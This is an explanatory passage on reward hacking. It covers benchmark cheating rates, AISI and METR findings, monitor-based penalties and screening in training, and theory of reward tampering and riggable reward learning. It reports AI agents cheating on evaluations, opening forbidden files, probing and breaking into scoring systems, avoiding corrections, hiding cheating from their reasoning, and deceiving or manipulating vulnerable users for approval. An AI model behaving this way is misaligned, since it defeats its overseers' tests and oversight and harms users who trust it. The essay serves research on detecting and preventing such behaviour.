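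Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation, and the faulty measure would need fixing even if models explored better. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 points of observed reward by completing laps, while the trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. A trained model that discovered laps would have gained only 2 points by switching. In the supervisor grid, the unpunished shortcut earns more than the safe route, so a model that explored better would find the shortcut and keep using it.

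### Whether stronger agents exploit more

In an early study of this question, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested reinforcement learning agents in four domains and found that stronger optimisation could raise the proxy reward while performance on the intended objective fell. A designer relying on that result would expect each new generation of models to exploit proxy rewards more.

Recent evidence is mixed. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, a set of tests from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer models on the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the shortcuts the researchers had planted, and used a smaller share of those they found. But GPT-5 still cheated on 95 per cent of the tasks that involved locating a photograph.

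The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating among the models it tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that the details of a model's training, including training to behave well, matter a great deal. The two findings are compatible because a more capable agent will notice more ways to cheat, but its training affects how often it uses them.

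### Three measurements from 2026

In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Several groups have since tried to measure how often this happens.

Phan and colleagues built tasks in which agents could cheat. In one, a manager tests how well the agent can design a protein that binds to a target. A leftover log contains the location of a colleague's submitted designs. Opening the colleague's file counts as cheating, even if the agent never uses what it reads, but noticing the log does not. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 found the file, wrote that it shouldn't look, and opened it in its next command. The overall score averages ten categories, including mathematics, coding, writing and board games.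 One category instead measures flattery, by how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated systems. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. A language model reviewed the records and flagged any attempt to leave the permitted area or break a rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for the five models, over 475 runs each. AISI regards its results as lower limits because the reviewer may miss some attempts.

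The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of reward hacking in December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) uses the usual definition of reward hacking, which does not require the agent to break an explicit rule. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports that rates across 25 scenarios range from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also carries out private evaluations for AI developers.

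Three models appear in both CheatBench and the tracker, and two more appear in different versions:

| Model | Cheating found by Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Gray Swan's rate as reported by Fakti, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% (original version) | 0.8% (version 6.2) |

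Claude Opus 5.5 is far below Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 in both sets of tests, which is good evidence that the models really differ. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the newer versions may cheat less, the tracker may give them fewer opportunities to cheat, or both.

### Why the rates differ so much

Researchers disagree about whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes work by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who examined 464 successful runs on security tests and found that 16, or 3.4 per cent, had succeeded by looking up published solutions or overwriting tests. *Every Model Cheats* itself also counts failed attempts, probing of the test's own systems, and searches that name the challenge, even if the agent never downloads a solution. This broader definition would give a higher figure for the same runs.

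The strictness of the instructions matters too. AISI gives its models explicit rules, whereas most of Phan and colleagues' tasks rely on common sense, as a job interviewer relies on candidates not to copy. They argue that nobody can list every dishonest way to do a job, and that an explicit ban may warn the agent that somebody is checking. They also measured what happened when they added a sentence to the prompt:

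| Agent | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but did little to reduce it in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference in cheating between the two models could therefore look much larger in a test with explicit rules than in one without them.

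An agent also can't succeed honestly in several CheatBench tasks. In the jigsaw task, the checker rejects the real number of pieces and accepts only a planted eight-digit number. In the writing task, a piece can at best tie with another candidate's, and only by being nearly identical to it. Phan and colleagues made success look possible, so an honest agent keeps trying and failing. This is a fair test of what an agent does when a checker is wrong, but it probably exaggerates how often the same agent would cheat on work it could finish honestly.

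Some of the behaviour also has little to do with exploiting a score. For example, agents lose marks for writing code in an interview that forbids it, even if the code leads to the right answer. The software category is closer to ordinary training on verifiable rewards. The agent has to fix a fault in a program, and the project's history already contains the fix. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for that fix, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 68 per cent of tasks. GPT-6 Sol still had an overall cheating rate of 72 per cent, so a good record in coding doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

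The software that connects a model to its tools can also change how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42 per cent of the time with its developer's software and 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative, although the choice made little difference on average for GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. A single rate for a model therefore may not apply to the software people use it with.

### When the evaluation is the measure

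Models can also exploit evaluations, and a model that cheats on one can look more capable than it is. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR did not regard its June figures as robust.

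A made-up example shows why cheating complicates such an estimate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take people eight hours, and it solves 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails the other 40.

| How the evaluator treats the 20 cheats | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | More than 8 hours |
| As failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | Less than 8 hours |
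| Leaves them out | 40 of 80, or 50% | 8 hours |

None of these ways of scoring the 20 tasks shows how many the model could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures is accurate only if the model couldn't have solved them honestly. Leaving them out is accurate only if they were as easy as the rest, but models may cheat most on the hardest tasks. To find out, the evaluator would need to run the tasks again with the loophole closed.

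AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, partly because it can't rely on the models to report their own cheating. The models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one case, a setup error by AISI had made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

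The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than at stealing the answers. The agent in the tomato garden can interfere only with its own view of the plants, but an agent with network access can look for the scorer outside the task. The designer therefore has to protect the scoring system as well as write a good rule for it.

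### Fixing the task

The simplest repair is to remove the fault. Phan and colleagues did this for a chess test in which the agent had access to a chess engine. The original prompt told agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do without help. The revised prompt said that the test was meant to measure the agent's ability against other players. Engine use fell from 90 to 15 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 30 per cent to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 games, but the fall for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance.

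The wording may have worked by making the task seem possible or by making using an engine seem less appropriate. The engine remained available, and GPT-6 Astra still used it in three games.

Closing the loophole itself is safer. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. In the faulty version, a function called run_tests checked each answer, but the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt gave the function's name but no other details about it. After 200 training steps, the model hacked 79 per cent of its evaluation problems, compared with about 0.1 per cent before training. Another 14 per cent of its answers were correct but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked.

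This repair works only for faults that somebody has found. Designers can look for them by trying to cheat their own tests. *Every Model Cheats* describes an agent built at the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100 per cent on a well-known set of programming tasks by adding a few lines of code that made every test report a pass. Such an agent can reveal a fault before training rewards a model for exploiting it, though it can't prove that no others remain.

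### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

A designer who can't find every loophole can use a monitor to look for hacks as they happen. Wong and colleagues compared two ways to treat the answers that a monitor flags. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged answer, while screening discards it so that it has no direct effect on training. Both worked when the monitor was perfect, meaning that it had access to the real test results. The final hacking rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9 per cent with screening. The models also solved slightly more problems than those trained without the loophole, which Wong and colleagues couldn't explain.

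Screening let some hacking through because it removed only answers that failed the real tests. A correct answer that also replaced the test function still earned full reward, so replacing the function became more common. A penalty trains the model to avoid hacks, whereas screening only stops it from learning from them.

Real monitors make mistakes. When Wong and colleagues reversed one in ten of the perfect monitor's verdicts, one of the three runs with a penalty learned to hack, and hacking averaged 15 per cent. They had set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, which may be too low for an unreliable monitor. Suppose that a pass earns 1, the model honestly solves one problem in twenty, and the monitor is right nine times in ten about both honest answers and hacks:

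| Penalty | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 | 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 |

With a penalty of 1, hacking still earns more reward than honest work. Honest work earns more once the penalty exceeds about 1.2. But a larger penalty also takes away more reward whenever the monitor flags honest work, and the model may learn to avoid harmless features of good answers. Wong and colleagues saw this problem in practice, where less accurate monitors were associated with worse programming.

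Screening with a poor monitor fails differently, because it may discard so many answers that the few missed hacks make up much of what remains. Most of the other remaining answers are wrong, so the missed hacks score much better by comparison and strongly influence the next update. Across the experiments, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four runs with screening and one with a penalty.

A monitor's overall accuracy matters less than which mistakes it makes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model used as a monitor, was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. Used with a penalty, it still gave some protection, but the trained model became worse at programming. In runs where hacking became established, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy during training. In one of these runs, the trained model's answers grew much longer, and the language-model monitor was bad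 at judging long answers. There were too few runs to show that the trained model had learned to evade the monitor.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties for hacking in a setting where it was easy to detect. Their model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both its solution and the program that checked it. Comparing the files before and after would expose a hack without the designer having to work out whether the answer was right. Penalties brought hacking below 20 per cent, and the model kept improving at the real task. Telling the model during training not to alter the tests stopped the hacking sooner but badly damaged its performance on the real task. The stricter wording of this instruction reduced its real success rate to zero.

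In these experiments, a hack kept part of its reward even under the largest penalty, which left it 0.25 points. That penalty could still deter hacking, because a model that solves more than a quarter of the problems earns more by working honestly. It would not deter hacking on problems that the model can hardly ever solve, where a hack gains the most over honest work.

Developers of leading models rarely publish comparisons that isolate the effect of a single change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it changed several things between the two models, including the text used in early training and the grading during reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better grading.

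### Models that are slow to learn to hack

Models don't always learn to exploit a loophole during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and hinted at the exploit in each problem. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. In one typical run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than reward. Some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts that were faulty but passed because the tests were incomplete.

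EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. GPT-OSS was much more likely to hack without being asked, using an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for Qwen.

Qwen 3 models can still learn to exploit faulty tests. Wong and colleagues' much smaller Qwen 3 model learned its hack within 100 steps, probably because every problem in their experiment had the same loophole. Once the model found it by chance, it could earn reward the same way on other problems. EleutherAI rewarded many different exploits, and learning one helped its model less with the others.

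Earlier training can also determine whether a model learns to hack. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. They then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the tests, about 1.2 per cent of them by cheating. After that, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning, and one ended up hacking more than 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, that model's hacking stayed near zero even though the loophole was still open throughout. It also solved about 78 per cent of the problems, its best result under any of the repairs.

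## Does revising a measure during training correct it or expose it to influence?

An agent in training keeps producing behaviour that nobody had seen when the designers chose its measure. Revising the measure lets people respond to that behaviour. But if the agent's behaviour affects the revisions, the agent may also raise its score by influencing them. Experiments and theory support both claims, and the outcome depends largely on where the revisions come from and whether the agent gains by changing them.

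### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues tested this question when they removed parts of their method one at a time. In one version, they collected every comparison at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them, so it kept the ball in play forever.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed after the comparisons stopped, and that the reward model had captured only part of the real reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed very few won points. The reward model would then have learned that losing a point is bad, but little about the value of winning one.

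In the full method, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons throughout training, but about half as often each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start but still let it adapt when the agent reached new situations.

### Repairing a written reward

When a written reward fails, designers can keep most of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction from comparisons and add it to the original. In their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* is

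r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here r_proxy is the reward that the designer wrote, and *g* is the correction, which starts at zero. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect runs from that policy and from a reference policy, and ask people which run in each pair is better.
3. Refit *g*, a neural network, to all the comparisons collected so far.

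The training loss for *g* has three parts. The first is the usual comparison loss, which pushes the repaired reward to agree with people's choices. The second applies to pairs the written reward already ranked correctly, and keeps the correction close to zero on both runs. The third applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction close to zero on the run people preferred. The method therefore tends to fix a wrong ranking by lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising the reward of the better one.

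In the eight-step vacuum world, for example, the written reward is the dirt count, which gives the cleaner 2 points and the dumper 4, but the owner prefers the cleaner. The table compares two corrections that would each put the cleaner 2 points ahead.

| Correction | Cleaner | Dumper | Agent that waits for all eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Add 0.8 for each Wait | 6 | 4 | 6.4 |
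| Deduct 1 for each Dump | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections rank the cleaner above the dumper, but rewarding Wait gives the highest score to an agent that leaves the whole floor dirty. Deducting points for Dump removes the incentive to make messes without rewarding inaction.

This preference for deductions suits written rewards that are too generous to bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known cases of reward hacking involve such rewards. The method weakens the two extra parts of the loss as the repaired reward improves, so it can still add points where the written reward was too harsh.

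Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used: traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and the tomato garden. They made the garden harder by moving the tomatoes, and the reference policy there had learned to water only some of them. Each round used 361 comparisons in the garden and in traffic, 1,521 in glucose control and 6,241 in the pandemic.

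After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than every alternative in three environments. In the traffic environment, it only matched ordinary online preference learning, which learns a whole reward from scratch and refits it as training continues. By the end, no alternative had beaten it in any environment. The repaired rewards also produced policies that outperformed the reference policies. This is an advantage over penalizing departures from a reference policy, which helps little when that policy is poor.

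Which runs were compared mattered as much as the loss. A rival method also added a learned correction to the written reward, but it compared the agent's own runs with each other. In the tomato garden, that agent headed for the square that makes every tomato look watered. The comparisons favoured runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the garden, and the agent never explored the rest. The reference policy supplied examples that the agent would not have produced on its own.

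These experiments simulated judges with a program that generated preferences from the true reward, with random errors, so they didn't test whether people would notice the same faults. Each method also had only three training runs. In glucose control, performance eventually declined when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs, so a repaired measure can still fail once the repairs stop.

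### When new comparisons make things worse

Ordinary online preference learning was much less stable in the same study. Its true performance rose and fell as it received more comparisons, because a small change in the learned reward could cause a large change in the policy.

In the tomato garden, one of these changes led the agent to earn reward repeatedly for the same tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had seen many pairs in which the better run visited more tomato squares. It learned to reward every entry into a tomato square, although the true reward in this version paid only for the first visit to each one. The agent then stayed at a single tomato. If the learned reward pays 1 point per step, doing this for 100 steps earns about 100 points, while the true reward is 1. The vacuum cleaner that collects the same dirt again and again earns repeated credit in the same way.

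More comparisons would usually correct such a mistake but could also introduce another. Without the true reward, a designer can't tell which round to stop at. Revision is therefore most useful when the designer also controls what each update may change, as the extra terms in the repair method's loss do.

### Steering the choice of objective

None of the agents so far had anything to gain from influencing the comparisons. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does have something to gain, because it expects to be given whichever objective the learning process produces. The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker objective will bring 10 points and the doctor objective only 1.

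Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what it knows about its parents:

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but not riggable |
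| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the objective it should expect to receive. In the last row, the child can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother and collects 10 points. Now suppose that the child loses a point by asking its mother, whichever objective it receives. It still asks her, because it would get 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking its father. The child gives up the point only to secure an easier goal, since asking her lowers its score from 10 to 9 under the banker objective and from 1 to 0 under the doctor objective.

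A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts that already determine the objective. Suppose a child learns its objective by asking one of its parents. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, the average answer is the same whichever parent the child asks, but when they disagree, the choice of parent still determines which objective the child learns.

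Even a process that isn't riggable can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it earns the point if the other side wins instead. A white win and a black win are equally likely to become the goal whether or not it flips the switch, so the process isn't riggable. But the program will flip the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

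Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simple learning algorithm on a small grid, where the agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The agent could visit either parent, collect money for the banker's reward or collect a stethoscope for the doctor's. If it asked neither parent, its objective was an equal mixture of the two rewards. The researchers compared this agent with one whose objective was always the answer the mother would give if asked, which they treated as correct.

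| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it can predict her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer, and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

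In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids asking because the answer would give it a harder objective. A vacuum cleaner that expected its owner to complain about noise would similarly have reason to clean only when the owner was out. The comparison favours the other agent by design, since the mother's answer defines both that agent's objective and the correct one. Even so, the ordinary agent's behaviour would be a problem under any sensible standard.

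The other agent illustrates a general remedy, in which the designer fixes a default policy and gives the agent the objective people would have chosen if the agent had followed that policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write down in an hour can write down a high reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

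The remedy limits revision. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that designers must settle a great deal in advance to make one uninfluenceable. The remedy can also discard useful corrections. The vacuum cleaner's owner might object to dumping dirt only after seeing it happen. If the default policy never dumps dirt, the owner would never have objected under that policy, so the agent can ignore the objection.

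### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a way to keep the objective open to correction without giving the agent a reason to interfere. They define "reward tampering" as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent that edits the program that counts the dirt is tampering, but the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt is not, because it exploits a bad measure without altering it.

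In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the agent's initial reward favors the opposite. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that change its reward settings directly. The table shows what three kinds of agent do, with scores for one step at the end of a game that has one diamond and two rocks.

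| How the agent plans | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn a point, then gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward, and expects later revisions to change its actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward, and plans as if that reward will never change | Passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

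An agent that judges future plans by its current reward has no reason to raise its score by editing the settings, since points awarded under an edited reward don't count. But if it currently wants rocks and foresees that a correction would make it remove them, it has a reason to avoid the correction. The agent in the last row ignores how a correction would change its later behavior, so it neither seeks out nor avoids the user, whose square happens to be on its way. After the correction, it replans with the new reward.

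An agent's training algorithm may determine how it treats revisions. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses of two standard methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning values an action as if the best known actions will follow it, so it may naturally ignore the effect of revisions on later behaviour. SARSA values an action by what the agent actually does next, so some variants may take that effect into account and learn to resist revision.

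The remedy assumes that the reward concerns the state of the world, not the reward settings themselves, and that changing the settings affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if, for example, people can read the agent's reward and cooperate only with an agent that has the right one. The agent then has a reason to change its reward to win their help.

Ignoring future revisions also makes an agent less careful. If it can't foresee that the owner may later care about the vase on the floor, it has no reason to avoid breaking it. An agent in an assistance game, which treats corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, can allow for several things the person might want. But it may ignore a valid correction if its model of human behaviour is wrong, and its incentive to gather information could lead it to press people for answers. Everitt and colleagues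 suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns what people want but doesn't resist when they change how it learns.

An agent can also tamper with the information its reward depends on, as the agent with the bucket on its head does. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest camera image. An agent that knows it is wearing a bucket would then get no credit for tomatoes it believes are dry. This works only if the designer can read the agent's beliefs correctly.

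### Training on users' approval

These designs concern agents that plan ahead, but language models can learn to influence people without planning to, because training reinforces whatever earned approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

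They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and created four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy:** Users described temptations such as drug use or violence and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
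- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the model more highly if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. New feedback didn't correct it, because the misled users also supplied the next round of ratings. In the booking case, even a sensible user would have given the wrong feedback, because the evidence of failure was hidden.

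Most real users wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into those who would and those who wouldn't, and included hints in each user's background. Some users seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while others seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately.

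Training favours this because it earns the most approval. Suppose that 98 users in every 100 reward honest advice and the other 2, who are vulnerable, reward encouragement. A model that is honest with everybody gets 98 thumbs up, and one that encourages everybody gets 2. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each group what it rewards gets all 100. Such a model is also hard to catch, because an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with vulnerable users.

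Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced it only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, even in models that had learned to manipulate.

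The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues admit that the way these users enjoyed harmful actions in the advice conversations was unrealistic. The booking result is the most convincing because it requires only that the user can't see what the software did.

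A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI said that May that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

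OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The case still supports both sides of the argument about revision, because a revision based on users' approval helped cause the problem and another revision ended it within days. The second revision, unlike the first, responded to people who were looking at the model's conduct as a whole, including conversations that had pleased the users in them.

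### Byrnes's objection and the best reply

Silver and Sutton propose to keep adjusting an agent's reward so that users report satisfaction with the results. Steven Byrnes objects that such an agent would learn to produce satisfied reports by whatever means work, even if they don't serve the user well. If people punish the lies they discover, the agent may learn to lie without being caught. On this view, feedback based only on what people can observe can't reliably teach an agent to care about anything else, and the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at hiding things.

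The best reply is that engineers have always dealt with bad behaviour by noticing it and changing the reward. Byrnes himself expects this to keep working for flagrant lying and cheating in present systems. An agent that keeps learning also gets feedback on each new situation soon after it arises, so its mistakes need not last long. Some of Silver and Sutton's signals are also hard to influence by talking. A language-teaching agent can persuade a pupil that lessons are going well, but this won't help the pupil pass an independent exam.

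Everitt and colleagues' work strengthens the reply in one respect. An agent that plans as though its current reward will never change has no reason to manipulate the user to get an easier reward later. But in Silver and Sutton's design, a second process chooses the reward, and it still depends on users' reports. Suppose a fitness coach can be rewarded either for improving users' sleep or for praising them. If users report a satisfaction of 7 out of 10 with the sleep coach and 9 with the praising coach, the second process will choose to reward praise, even though neither coach planned to influence that choice.

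The evidence from Williams and colleagues therefore favours Byrnes's argument where the people giving feedback either can't see the harm or welcome it. Silver and Sutton have the stronger case where harm shows up quickly in measurements that the agent can change only by changing the harm itself. Neither argument helps much with irreversible harm, because a later correction can't undo it.

### When people's preferences change

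People's real wishes change, and an agent can help to change them, though the discussion so far has treated them as a fixed standard that an agent might misread or misreport. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents these changes with a family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences a person might hold. The value of an event can then depend on which preferences we use to judge it, and the agent's actions can affect which preferences the person has next.

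Suppose an agent recommends how to spend ten evenings. The user initially values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of scrolling through short videos at 2. After two evenings of scrolling, the user values scrolling at 8 and reading at 1. Reading doesn't change these values.

| Preferences that count | Ten evenings of reading | Ten evenings of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user starts with | 60 | 20 |
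| Those the user has on each evening | 60 | 68 |
| Those the user ends with | 60 | 80 |

An agent that follows the user's starting preferences will recommend reading, while one that follows the user's current or final preferences will recommend scrolling and change the user's tastes in the process. Many people would call that manipulation and conclude that the agent should follow the starting preferences.

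The numbers would be identical if the activity were playing the piano instead of scrolling, and the user found it tedious for two evenings and then loved it. But the rule that protected the user from the videos would now prevent the agent from suggesting a hobby the user would be glad to have taken up. No rule based only on these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural ways to define what an agent should aim for when preferences can change. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. For instance, a user might prefer reading to playing the piano, but would prefer the piano after learning to play. An agent that acted only when the user's earlier and later preferences agreed could recommend neither.

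## Does a trained model pursue its measure as the textbook agent does?

Russell and Norvig's rational agent picks whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure. A training algorithm produces a policy by making some actions more likely and others less likely, so the trained policy may or may not aim to maximise that measure. The difference affects what an agent will do in a new situation and how far the damage from a faulty measure can spread.

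### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people confuse these two kinds of agent. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. He thinks reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out that the button drives its training. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish, not an interest in the button. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons and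 ignore rubbish.

Training selects policies that earn high reward, but Turner argues that these policies need not seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs need conditions that fail outside small problems. For example, they require the agent to try every action at least once, which would soon destroy a real robot.

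Even if this argument is right, a bad measure can still cause bad behavior, because the vacuum cleaner can learn to dump dirt without pursuing its score. The argument does change what we should expect if the machine gains access to the counter that records its points. The textbook agent would raise the count directly, while the trained one would probably keep dumping dirt.

Turner later limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards without a model of the environment. These methods include group relative policy optimisation. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses plans by their predicted reward, is designed to optimise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said that he had not analysed language models, which learn much before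 reinforcement learning begins.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

If training strengthens whatever accompanies reward, an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the measure is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specifies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

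In the video game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

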